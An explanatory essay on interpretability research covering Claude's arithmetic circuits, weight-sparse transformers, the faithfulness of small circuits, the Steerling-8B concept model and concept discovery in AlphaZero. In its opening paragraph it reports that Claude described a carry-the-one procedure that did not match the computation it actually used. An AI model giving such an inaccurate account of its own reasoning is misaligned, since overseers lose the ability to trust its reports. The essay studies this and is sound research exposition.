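Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude to answer the sum in one word and then briefly explain how it got there. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for its answer showed the same two paths as before, not this procedure. They suggest that Claude learned to add separately from learning to explain addition, which it learned by imitating explanations in its training text. Asking a model how it did something therefore isn't enough to find out. A model that writes out its steps before answering might use them, but here Claude explained its answer afterwards.

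The feature for 6 + 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6, earlier ones had lasted about 39 minutes, and the next number was 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction for the year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does the adding, since nothing in the text mentions a sum.

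### What the graph leaves unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even there they think they found only a small part of what the model was doing. Anthropic says in its post about the two papers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, that it doesn't understand how models do most of the things they do.

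Some of what is missing appears in the graph as "error nodes". The substitute never matches Claude's neurons exactly, so the researchers use these nodes to add the difference back in. This makes the totals correct, but nobody can interpret the nodes. In tests on a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best substitute without error nodes picked the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts. The researchers had left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

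The method also copies the attention patterns from the original model and treats them as fixed, so the graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. This may not matter much for 36 + 59. For the journal reference, however, most of the difficulty is in recognising that there is something to add and finding the two numbers, which Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work.

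### Later work on arithmetic

Researchers have found divisions similar to Claude's two paths in other models and with other methods. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied three open models with 6 to 8 billion weights and found that the models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. A number's position along the spring gives its size, and its position around the spring gives something like a remainder. For example, position around a circle that repeats every ten numbers gives the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add with a version of the Clock, though they couldn't establish how the neurons combine the helices for the two numbers being added.

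Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues give a less orderly description in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, arguing that language models solve sums with a "bag of heuristics". They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an input within a certain range, and make matching answers more likely. No single neuron gets the sum right, but together they usually do. The two descriptions may not conflict, because a neuron that responds to one stretch of the helix would, when examined on its own, look like a rule about a range of numbers.

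The 2026 papers study how widely these parts are shared. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same neurons handle a sum in symbols, in words and in computer code, and *Beyond the Readout* (2026) argues that different operations share a common representation of numbers. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted a model's representation of a number from one sum into another. In the early and middle layers, this made the original answer less likely, so the model was still using the number at that stage. The paper also says that there is not yet a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic.

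### What carries over from the small network

The last-digit path in Claude adds modulo 10, much as the small network adds modulo 113. Both networks also split the problem into rough calculations that give a single answer only when combined. In the small network, a single frequency can't separate 95 from 103, and in Claude, an estimate of 92 can't separate 95 from 94. Someone who had studied the small network would have known to look for this kind of split in Claude.

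Researchers haven't explained addition in the large network with exact formulas, as they did in the small one. Nanda and colleagues could write formulas for what most of the small network's neurons compute, replace the neurons with those formulas, and test the result on every possible sum. Lindsey and colleagues have labeled groups of features in Claude and described how it handles particular prompts, but their description includes error nodes.

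Scale is only one possible reason for the difference. Claude also does a different task, since ordinary sums don't wrap round, and it learned from text instead of from a complete set of examples. Small networks can also learn ordinary addition, and Barez and colleagues cite several studies of them. In one, Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez found that a one-layer transformer works out the digits of a long sum in parallel, with separate steps for carrying. Its method is therefore closer to the one Claude described than Claude's actual method is.

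The complexity claim is about systems that can do something interesting, and the small network is not capable enough to be a counterexample. But limited ability doesn't make a network easy to understand. Two thirds of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained solved the same simple task in ways the researchers had not worked out, so some of the difficulty must come from something other than how much a network can do.

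Claude is a better test, and the result is mixed. People can follow how it adds 36 and 59, and can change its answers by changing the parts they have labelled, so at least some of a capable system can be understood. But they found no satisfying account for three quarters of the prompts, so this work doesn't refute the complexity claim if that claim is about whole models.

A computer can test whether Claude can add two-digit numbers by trying all 8,100 sums, so this doesn't require an explanation of how Claude adds. An explanation would be more useful for the journal reference, where the text doesn't explicitly tell the model to add, and no one can list all the texts in which it might have to.

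## Language models trained with few connections

Researchers who trace Claude's arithmetic have to read a substitute network, because the original has too many tangled connections to follow. Most language models are "dense", meaning each neuron connects to thousands of others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained at OpenAI with very few connections, so that people could read the models themselves. Rudin recommends the same approach for courts and hospitals.

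The idea is that superposition spreads a concept over many neurons, which takes many connections, so a model with few connections can use it less.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code that other OpenAI models had written. After each training step adjusts the weights, the program keeps only those furthest from zero in each of the model's grids of weights and sets the rest to zero. If a grid contains 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.05 and may keep two weights, the program keeps 0.9 and −0.7. A later step can make a zeroed weight large enough to be kept. The model starts with all its weights, and the number kept usually falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is left.

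To find out whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks. In each one, the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as closing quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, the researchers then looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it.

The search gives every part of the model a switch. Switching a part off freezes its activation at the average over the training text. A program adjusts the switches, but not the weights, to keep the loss on the task low while leaving as few parts on as possible. The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

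The parts, or nodes, include neurons and "channels". A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. A channel is one place in the list. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes, so a circuit in which a neuron reads one channel and writes to another has three nodes and two edges. Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by the average number of edges in a model's circuits, where fewer is better.

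The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted Python code about equally well. Freezing only the parts in a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits contain parts that the model needs.

### How one model closes a quotation

In Python, a string has to close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full.

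Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One detects a mark of either kind. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign indicates the type.

An attention step then carries the quote type to the end of the text. In attention, each earlier token has a key, which helps determine its weight, and a value, which is the information it passes on. The step outputs a weighted average of the values. Here the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. In `print('hello`, the opening quote gets most of the weight, so the average is negative and the model predicts a closing single quote. If the opening quote is double, the average is positive and the model predicts a closing double quote.

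The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, and this circuit uses nine of them. The account therefore explains how the model closes quotations, but not everything these parts do. One node in the circuit has much the same meaning throughout the training text. It is positive inside double quotation marks, negative inside single ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues picked it as a good example and say that not every node has such a consistent meaning.

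### How another model counts brackets

A Python list such as `[4, 7, 2]` closes with one bracket, while a nested list such as `[[4, 7, 2]]` closes with two. The researchers' simplified circuit for telling the two kinds of list apart has 7 nodes and 4 edges.

The model first detects opening brackets. An attention step then gives every token so far equal weight, so it averages the detector's activation over those tokens. A later attention step compares this average with a threshold, and if the average is higher, the model predicts two closing brackets.

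An average is not a count, though, and the difference matters when the text is long. Suppose the detector is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token, and the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket (wrong) |
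| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two brackets (wrong) |

The numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in the real model. When they made a nested list very long, the whole model, not just the circuit, closed it with one bracket. When they put a comment with unmatched opening brackets before a flat list, the model predicted two closing brackets. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

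This prediction is better evidence than the size of the circuit. By reading the model, the researchers predicted an error on inputs they had not used to find the circuit, and the error also appeared in ordinary dense models that nobody had read. That counts against the worth claim, because the explanation was useful even for models it didn't describe. The error doesn't prove that the dense models also take an average, since another method could fail on long lists too. Much larger models may also count brackets differently.

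To get a short account, the researchers also removed redundant parts by hand, strengthened others to compensate, and left 48 neurons and 11 attention channels out of the description. They are "reasonably confident" about this account, and more confident about the one for the quotation circuit. They chose to examine circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains one harder circuit only in part. If a program contains `current = set()`, then `current` is a collection, and later code should add to it with `.add`. If the program contains `current = ""`, then `current` is text, and later code should add to it with `+=`. The model seems to use one attention step to copy the variable's name onto the token that shows its type. When the name comes up again, another attention step finds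 the token with the matching name and copies the type from it. According to the paper, partial explanations like this still help to predict what the model will do.

### Moving the Pareto frontier

Someone looking for a flat might care only about the rent and the journey to work. A flat is on the Pareto frontier if no other flat is better in one respect and at least as good in the other. Among flats on the frontier, a shorter journey always means a higher rent. But a new railway line can move the frontier by shortening the journey from some flats while their rent stays the same.

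For the sparse models, the two quantities are loss on Python code and circuit size. When Gao and colleagues kept the model's size fixed and removed more weights, the circuits got smaller and the loss got worse. This is movement along the frontier, as the trade-off claim predicts.

The researchers then made the layers wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. The circuits got smaller and the loss improved, so the tradeoff between capability and simplicity became less severe. A wider model has more possible places for the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them, which makes the neuron easier to understand.

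The wider model can also take longer to describe, because the description has to record which weights are nonzero. This takes about 8 bits per nonzero weight if one weight in 100 is nonzero, and about 11 if one in 1,000 is. As with Legg's predictor, the longer description doesn't make the model harder to understand.

So the trade-off claim is false if it means that making a model easier to understand always makes it less capable. But widening the model took more compute, and someone with a fixed amount of compute would still face the trade-off, because they would get a much more capable model by training a dense one.

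### What the readable model costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of similar capability. Willison says anybody can train a conversational model for $100. By Gao and colleagues' estimate, a sparse equivalent would cost $10,000 to $100,000 to train. CORELS also needed extra computing to be interpretable, but far less.

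In an appendix, the researchers explain that an AI chip gets most of its computing power from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way, and about 60 trillion by other means. The nonzero weights of a sparse model are scattered, so the chip must either multiply all the zeros too or use its slower circuits. A chip made for sparse models would need extra space for the wiring that takes each weight to the right place. The researchers conclude that sparse models can never match dense ones in efficiency, although they expect to reduce the gap. One current inefficiency is that many neurons stop contributing during training.

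Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in 2026. Gao and colleagues say their sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities", meaning those of the best models available. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao treats having to train new models as a drawback worth accepting because the circuits are so clean.

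In a forum post that shares the paper's title (2025), Gao hopes to train one fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, a more modest aim than replacing commercial models. This model could help researchers develop a general theory of how such systems think. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked in a comment on the post how the method would scale to the circuits behind a model's goals and important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

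Gao and colleagues don't have an answer to that yet. They expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be very large, and people might need AI tools to interpret them. They also accept that capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description. If so, the complexity claim would be right about those tasks, and removing connections wouldn't help.

### Bridges to ordinary models

Since most people will keep using dense models, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing dense model and added "bridges" that convert the activations of one into those of the other at each stage.

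Bridges are trained to convert activations accurately between the two models. Training also runs text through the first layers of one model, converts the activations, and passes them through the remaining layers of the other. The resulting prediction should match the dense model's. This prevents the two models from giving the same answers while working in unrelated ways, at least at the points where the bridges connect them.

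The researchers tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. They gave it text that opened with a double quotation mark, then changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark type to "single". When they converted this change and applied it to the dense model, the probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. In another test, they changed a channel that helps the sparse model distinguish lines starting with `while`, which need a colon, from lines starting with `return`. This made the dense model more likely to add a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

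These results show that researchers can use the sparse model to find activations that control the dense model's behaviour, but not that the dense model determines the type of quotation mark in the same two steps. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. To save computing, they suggest bridging only a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception. This wouldn't explain the whole model, but it might still help with safety.

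Sparse training may also be less necessary than it seemed in 2025, because Arora and colleagues found that ordinary models can already be described fairly sparsely in terms of their neurons. But a sparse description of a dense model still leaves out many small connections, most of which don't exist in a weight-sparse model.

### What a single weight does

A circuit explains what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do something else in other text. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried to explain individual weights across all the kinds of text a model was trained on (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*).

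For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They showed these places to a language model, which proposed up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and calculated how much of the damage this repaired:

recovery = 1 − (*L*₁ − *L*₀) / (*L*₂ − *L*₀).

*L*₀ is the model's normal loss, *L*₂ is its loss without the weight, and *L*₁ is its loss with the weight present only where the rule applies. If these are 2.3400, 2.3404 and 2.3401, the recovery is 0.75, which is just enough to pass. When the weight is present only where the rule does not apply, it must undo no more than a quarter of the increase in loss from removing it, and the rule may cover no more than half of the text. Otherwise a rule such as "always" would pass.

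One weight in Gao and colleagues' model has practically all of its effect at the words "import" and "from". A neuron's label can leave out a lot. For example, one neuron responds mostly to numbers, but its nine incoming weights matter for different kinds of number, such as those with one, two or three digits.

In the strictest test, a rule had to work reliably on ten new samples of text. The table shows how many of the nonzero weights passed:

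| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| A sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| A dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

The study's abstract gives a higher range of 12 to 31 per cent for the sparse models, but even the strict figures show a large difference between sparse and dense models. Weights that affected the model's predictions more were more likely to have a rule. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the most important weights passed.

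Most of the nonzero weights still failed. This could be partly because the rules are too crude. They rarely involve more than two or three neighbouring tokens, so they can't easily express a condition such as "inside an unfinished quotation". A weight with that role would count as unexplained. Even a rule that passes only shows when a weight matters, without explaining what it contributes.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the great majority of weights in the sparse models are explained, if zero weights count as explained. About 99 per cent of the weights in Gao and colleagues' model are zero, so over 99 per cent are explained on that basis, nearly all of them because they are zero. Knowing that two parts of a network aren't connected is useful, as it is in the worm, but it doesn't explain what the connected parts do.

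### Whether a small circuit is a good explanation

Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability, since a small circuit can still be hard to understand, as Thompson's was. They also average the sizes using the geometric mean, so one circuit that is too large to understand makes little difference to a model's score. For circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100 edges, while the arithmetic mean is 505.

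The search may also find a small circuit that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained small models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones. But the same kind of search found a circuit for a nonsense task. The model had to continue "when leo went to the woods" with "is", and the same words about Rita with "when". About 30 nodes were enough to do this with over 95 per cent accuracy, while the sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10.

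The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so the search must have created the behaviour by switching off particular parts. A commenter on the post explains that many parts of a large network have effects that normally cancel out, so someone who can remove any of them can leave whatever combination gives the desired answer.

Drori found the same problem in a sensible task. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the pronoun of the opposite sex to the second. Drori then tried sentences with two names of the same sex, where the two rules give different answers. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time, so it couldn't have been relying on the second rule. Yet in many of the 77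 successful searches, the circuit followed that rule and was almost always wrong. Such a circuit would give a reader a clear and simple but false explanation of how the model chooses pronouns.

These results may not apply fully to the circuits in the original paper. Drori switched parts off by setting them to zero instead of their average value because this made the circuits smaller, but now suspects that using averages would have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues used averages, and they compared their bracket circuit with the whole model on lists unlike the ones they had used to find it. Many of Drori's circuits failed this kind of test.

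The commenter suggests making such a check part of the search. A second program would switch some of the discarded parts back on, choosing the ones that do the most harm, and the circuit would count only if it still worked. Drori wants to know whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits than dense ones under a stricter test like this. If so, the factor of 16 would be much better evidence that sparse models are easier to understand.

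## A language model built around named concepts

Gao and colleagues removed connections from their models and then had to work out what the remaining ones meant. The company Guide Labs instead chose meanings first when it built Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. The model scores each word it might write by adding up contributions from a long list of concepts, many of which, such as "academic and commercial publishing", were named before training began.

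Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), calls the model the first inherently interpretable language model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that building a model this way reduces its capability only slightly, that the reduction doesn't grow with scale, and that larger models of this kind are easier to understand. This contradicts the claim that capability and interpretability trade off.

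### Predicting concepts before the answer

The design goes back to the concept bottleneck models that Koh and colleagues described in 2020. Unlike an ordinary image classifier, which predicts the answer directly from the photograph, a concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of properties that people have named, then decides from that list alone. A bird classifier might estimate whether the bird has a red breast, a thin beak and webbed feet, then compute a weighted sum of those estimates for each species. If it has mistaken a shadow for webbed feet, the user can correct that entry and get a new answer. The weighted sum shows how each property affected the answer, so the last step needs no separate explanation, which is what Rudin asks for.

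Somebody has to label the training examples with the concepts as well as the answers, and no list of concepts covers everything. A classifier that uses only those three properties can't separate two species that share them. In 2024 Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, who later led the design of Steerling's architecture, and her colleagues added a second set of concepts that nobody names in advance. These are meant to pick up whatever the named ones miss.

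A concept can also carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. For example, a concept named "sports" might also record a person's gender if that helps the model predict the next word. The model's arithmetic would still be correct, but a reader would misunderstand it.

### Labelling more than a trillion tokens

Madsen and colleagues found no existing list of concepts broad enough for a general language model, so they made one. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had Mistral Small, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, tag each one. A passage about how a Pokémon game produces rare "shiny" creatures got tags such as "video-games", "shiny-mechanics" and "how-to".

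This produced about 14 million different tags. A program grouped them by meaning into 80,000 clusters, putting "missing pet" and "missing dog" together, for example. The researchers discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had Mistral Small name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final library has 33,732 concepts, of which 38 per cent belong to science and 8 per cent to medicine.

They then trained a much smaller model to recognise the concepts and ran it over 1.5 trillion tokens of text. Its labels are fairly loose. Mistral Small rated them 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 (concept absent) to 5 (concept central to the passage), compared with 3.62 for the original tags.

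### How a score splits into concepts

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which is trained to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. This also helps with interpretability, because a researcher can test how much a word matters by replacing it with a blank, a kind of input the model was trained on.

An ordinary transformer does most of the work. For each position in the text it produces a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*. A concept module then estimates how active each known concept is, from 0 to 1, and does the same for about 101,000 unknown concepts. Every concept has its own list of 4,096 numbers, which the module multiplies by the concept's activation. Adding these up gives a known part, *k*, and an unknown part, *u*. The remainder, *r*, is whatever is left of *h*:

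*h* = *k* + *u* + *r*

To score a possible token *y*, the last layer multiplies each number in *h* by a weight for that token and adds the results, which is written *h* · *W*ᵧ. Because this step involves only multiplication and addition, the score splits in the same way:

score of *y* = *k* · *W*ᵧ + *u* · *W*ᵧ + *r* · *W*ᵧ

The known part splits further into one contribution per concept. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at once.

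Suppose the text is "After forty minutes she took the bread out of the", and the model is choosing between "oven" and "bag". With invented numbers, the split might look like this:

| Contribution | Score for "oven" | Score for "bag" |
|---|---|---|
| Known: baking | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Known: kitchen appliances | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Known: grocery shopping | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Unknown concepts | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Remainder | 0.7 | 0.5 |
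| Total | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Each extra point of score multiplies a token's probability by about 2.7, so a lead of five points makes "oven" about 150 times as likely as "bag". Without running the model again, a reader can calculate that setting "baking" to zero and leaving the other rows alone would change the totals to 4.4 and 2.1, making "oven" only about 10 times as likely.

The sum is exact by definition, because the remainder is whatever makes it come out right. One could split any language model's scores this way by choosing some named directions, subtracting them, and calling the rest a remainder. Steerling differs in that its training rewards a small remainder and sometimes drops the remainder altogether, so that the model can't rely on it.

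### How much bypasses the named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of each score that comes from the concept module, ignoring plus and minus signs. That share was 87.6 per cent for the base model and 89.3 per cent for the version trained to follow instructions. But this measure counts known and unknown concepts together. In the bread example, the module would account for 91 per cent of the score for "oven", although the named concepts contribute only 61 per cent. In the real models, the share from named concepts could be much lower than the published figures.

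The unknown concepts are also a weak substitute for named ones, because people have to work out what each one means after training. They are trained to reproduce whatever the correct known concepts leave out of *h*, much as a sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce activations.

Removing the remainder would force everything through the concepts. The researchers tried this on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and its loss was clearly worse throughout training. It scored about 31 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings, compared with 36 per cent for the model with a remainder and 25 per cent for guessing. So they kept the remainder. In this experiment, removing the unreadable remainder made the model less capable, as the trade-off claim predicts.

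### Whether the cost grows with scale

To find out what the concept module costs, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: next-token models with and without the module, and diffusion models with and without it. Each family had four compute budgets. Within a budget they trained several sizes of model, giving the smaller ones more text, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. They then fitted trends across the budgets. This is what the trends imply for a tenfold increase in compute:

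| Family | Best model size grows by a factor of | Loss falls by |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 3.4 | 12.9% |
| Next-token with concepts | 4.2 | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | 4.3 | 11.5% |
| Diffusion with concepts | 4.9 | 15.3% |

The paper describes the module's effect as a "small, fixed" offset in these trends, and the offset appears in both columns. A change in the best model size only means that developers should put more of their compute into a larger model and less into text. But a change in how fast the loss falls would compound, because each further tenfold increase in compute would widen or narrow the gap.

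Here the loss falls faster with the module, so the gap should narrow. If this trend continued, the concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones, but Madsen and colleagues don't claim this. They think the smallest concept models are at a disadvantage because the library is the same size however small the model is. In the smallest one, the module takes up 89 per cent of the parameters. Larger models lose this disadvantage, which makes the trend look steeper than it is.

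The result for Steerling-8B supports their explanation. Its actual loss was 2.72. Extending the steep trend in a straight line predicted a loss of 2.25, while a curve that levels off came much closer, predicting 2.61.

So the study found no sign that the loss of capability from using concepts grows with scale, but it covered a narrower range of compute than the paper suggests. The abstract mentions three orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000. The budgets in the appendix run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, and the budgets for models with and without concepts overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. Steerling-8B used nearly 250 times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and it has no counterpart without concepts. Training one would be expensive, but without it nobody can say how much capability is lost by using concepts at that size.

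The module makes up about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B's parameters, a very small overhead compared with the extra computing that weight-sparse training needs. Madsen and colleagues calculate that this share would fall below 1 per cent in the largest models if the library stayed the same size, but they hope to expand the library to millions of concepts.

### Whether larger models were easier to read

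Four measures of interpretability improved with compute in both kinds of concept model. Larger models were better at recognising concepts in new text, kept the known and unknown parts more separate, and sent more of each score through the module. The tokens each concept favoured also matched its name better. This last improvement is the most interesting because training did not directly reward it.

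Steerling-8B scored slightly below the forecasts from the small models on two measures. The module contributed 87.6 per cent of the score instead of the forecast 91.5, and the match between names and tokens was 3.77 out of 5 instead of 3.87. The overlap between known and unknown concepts, where lower is better, was 1.55. The paper emphasises that this was better than a forecast of 2.16, but it was worse than a second forecast of 0.62, which treated model size and amount of text separately and fitted the small models better. Instruction training then raised the overlap to 2.86.

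### The benchmark comparison

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, each of which they say used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The base model's average over seven benchmarks was within about 10 per cent of its peers':

| Base model | Average score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
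| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

The peers average 57.8, so Steerling is 6.2 points, or 11 per cent, behind. However, five of the seven benchmarks are multiple choice, and guessing on those while getting nothing right on the other two would give an average of about 25. Counting only points above that baseline, Steerling is 19 per cent behind. It is also weak at competition mathematics, where it gets 8 per cent correct, compared with 31 per cent for LLaDA, another diffusion model.

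The version that people would actually chat with does worse. On six benchmarks, the instruction-trained Steerling averaged 33.6, while five similar models averaged 45.4.

We can't tell from these comparisons how much the named concepts reduce performance, because the peers had more compute, which favours them, and the models also differ in training text and design. Some of Steerling's weaknesses also have causes other than the concepts. Its builders say they used too little mathematics and code at first, and hid too many tokens late in training, which lowered its scores on some tests of knowledge and reasoning until they corrected it. The comparison shows that a model with named concepts can be roughly as good as ordinary models from a few years ago. All the models in the table are far less capable than the strongest ones of 2026, and nobody has published a model of that strength with a concept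 module.

### Who decided that the concepts were meaningful

An AI model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so the researchers tested the names on people. Nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages labelled with each of 100 concepts, but did not see the labels. They wrote their own names for the concepts and rated whether the words formed a recognisable idea. They said yes in 55 per cent of cases and called 17 per cent incoherent, with the rest in between.

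Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Mistral Small's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. Names taken from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that the names suit the passages, although the test covered about one concept in a thousand.

It isn't evidence that the trained model uses the concepts as their names suggest. To test that, the researchers used Mistral Small, which compared each sampled concept's name with the tokens the concept favoured most and gave the 3.77 mentioned above. On its scale, 3 means that many tokens are off topic and 4 means that most fit. Mistral Small also tagged the passages and named the clusters, so if it misunderstands a subject, the mistake could go unnoticed at every stage. Its scoring doesn't seem lenient, though, since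 people who rated some of the same passage labels gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

### What happens before the last step

In the bread example, the table shows that "baking" made "oven" more likely, but not how the model detected that the sentence was about baking. The 32 ordinary transformer layers before the concept module do that, and they contain most of the model's parameters. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the entire model.

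The problem is worse for tasks that take several steps of reasoning, because most of the concepts are topics. If the model has to complete "36 + 59 =", a concept for arithmetic could raise the scores of all numbers, but picking out 95 would take something like Claude's two paths, which a list of topics wouldn't contain.

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any effect on its decisions. This can't be literally true, since the concepts' contributions are part of every score. But the earlier layers might have already determined the choice of "oven" and activated "baking" as a result, in which case the table would describe the decision without explaining it.

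Experiments on steering provide some evidence that the concepts do have an influence. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's direction to the network's layers while it was writing, and Mistral Small rated the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read. After the main training run, the averages for 72 concepts were:

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
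| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the concept's direction | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Steering brought out the concept most strongly but made the writing worse, and some of the less common concepts stayed inactive however strongly the researchers steered them. Further training that included steering raised the two scores to 1.25 and 1.06. The concepts can therefore change what the model writes about, although simply asking for a paragraph about publishing might work as well.

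### Outside evaluations

There is little independent evidence so far. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports an attempt to correct errors by overriding Steerling-8B's concept activations, alongside experiments on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It concludes overall that such methods can't correct a model's errors even when its internal representations are nearly perfect. But it describes all 33,732 of Steerling-8B's concepts as medical, when only 8 per cent are. If the attempt relied on medical detail that the concept library lacks, its failure is weaker evidence about concept bottlenecks in general.

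*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable. The paper diagrams the architecture but doesn't test the model, so the benchmark scores and interpretability measures above are Guide Labs' own, and the company also offers the model as a product. But it has released both versions of the model, so other researchers could rerun the benchmarks and measure how much of each score comes from the named concepts alone.

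## Chess ideas taken from AlphaZero

The named concepts in Steerling-8B came from human-written text, so its builders were unlikely to learn anything new from them. A system that outperforms every person might also use ideas that nobody has named. If the worth claim is right, people should either fail to extract those ideas or find them useless.

Chess is a good place to test this, because players have recorded and analysed games for centuries and an expert can usually tell when an idea is unfamiliar. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Its neural network takes a position and estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. To choose a move, AlphaZero uses these estimates to search possible continuations, focusing mainly on the most promising ones. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates better match the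 search's choices and the results of the games.

### Human ideas that AlphaZero found for itself

AlphaZero never saw a human game, but it rediscovered much of what people know about chess. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that simple formulas fitted to the network's activations could accurately predict many of the concepts players use to judge a position. Many of these concepts became predictable from the activations at around the same stage of training, when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was also developing quickly.

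People can find familiar ideas inside a superhuman system, but a chess player wouldn't learn anything from them, and they may be only part of what the system uses. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in deeper layers. The deeper layers may represent positions using concepts that people don't have, or they may hold the same concepts in a form that is harder to detect.

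Both studies looked for concepts that people had supplied, so neither could find a new one.

### Finding ideas missing from human games

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for concepts without starting from a list of human ones. They treated a concept as a direction in one of the network's layers, represented by a list *v* of numbers, one for each neuron. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its number in *v* and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

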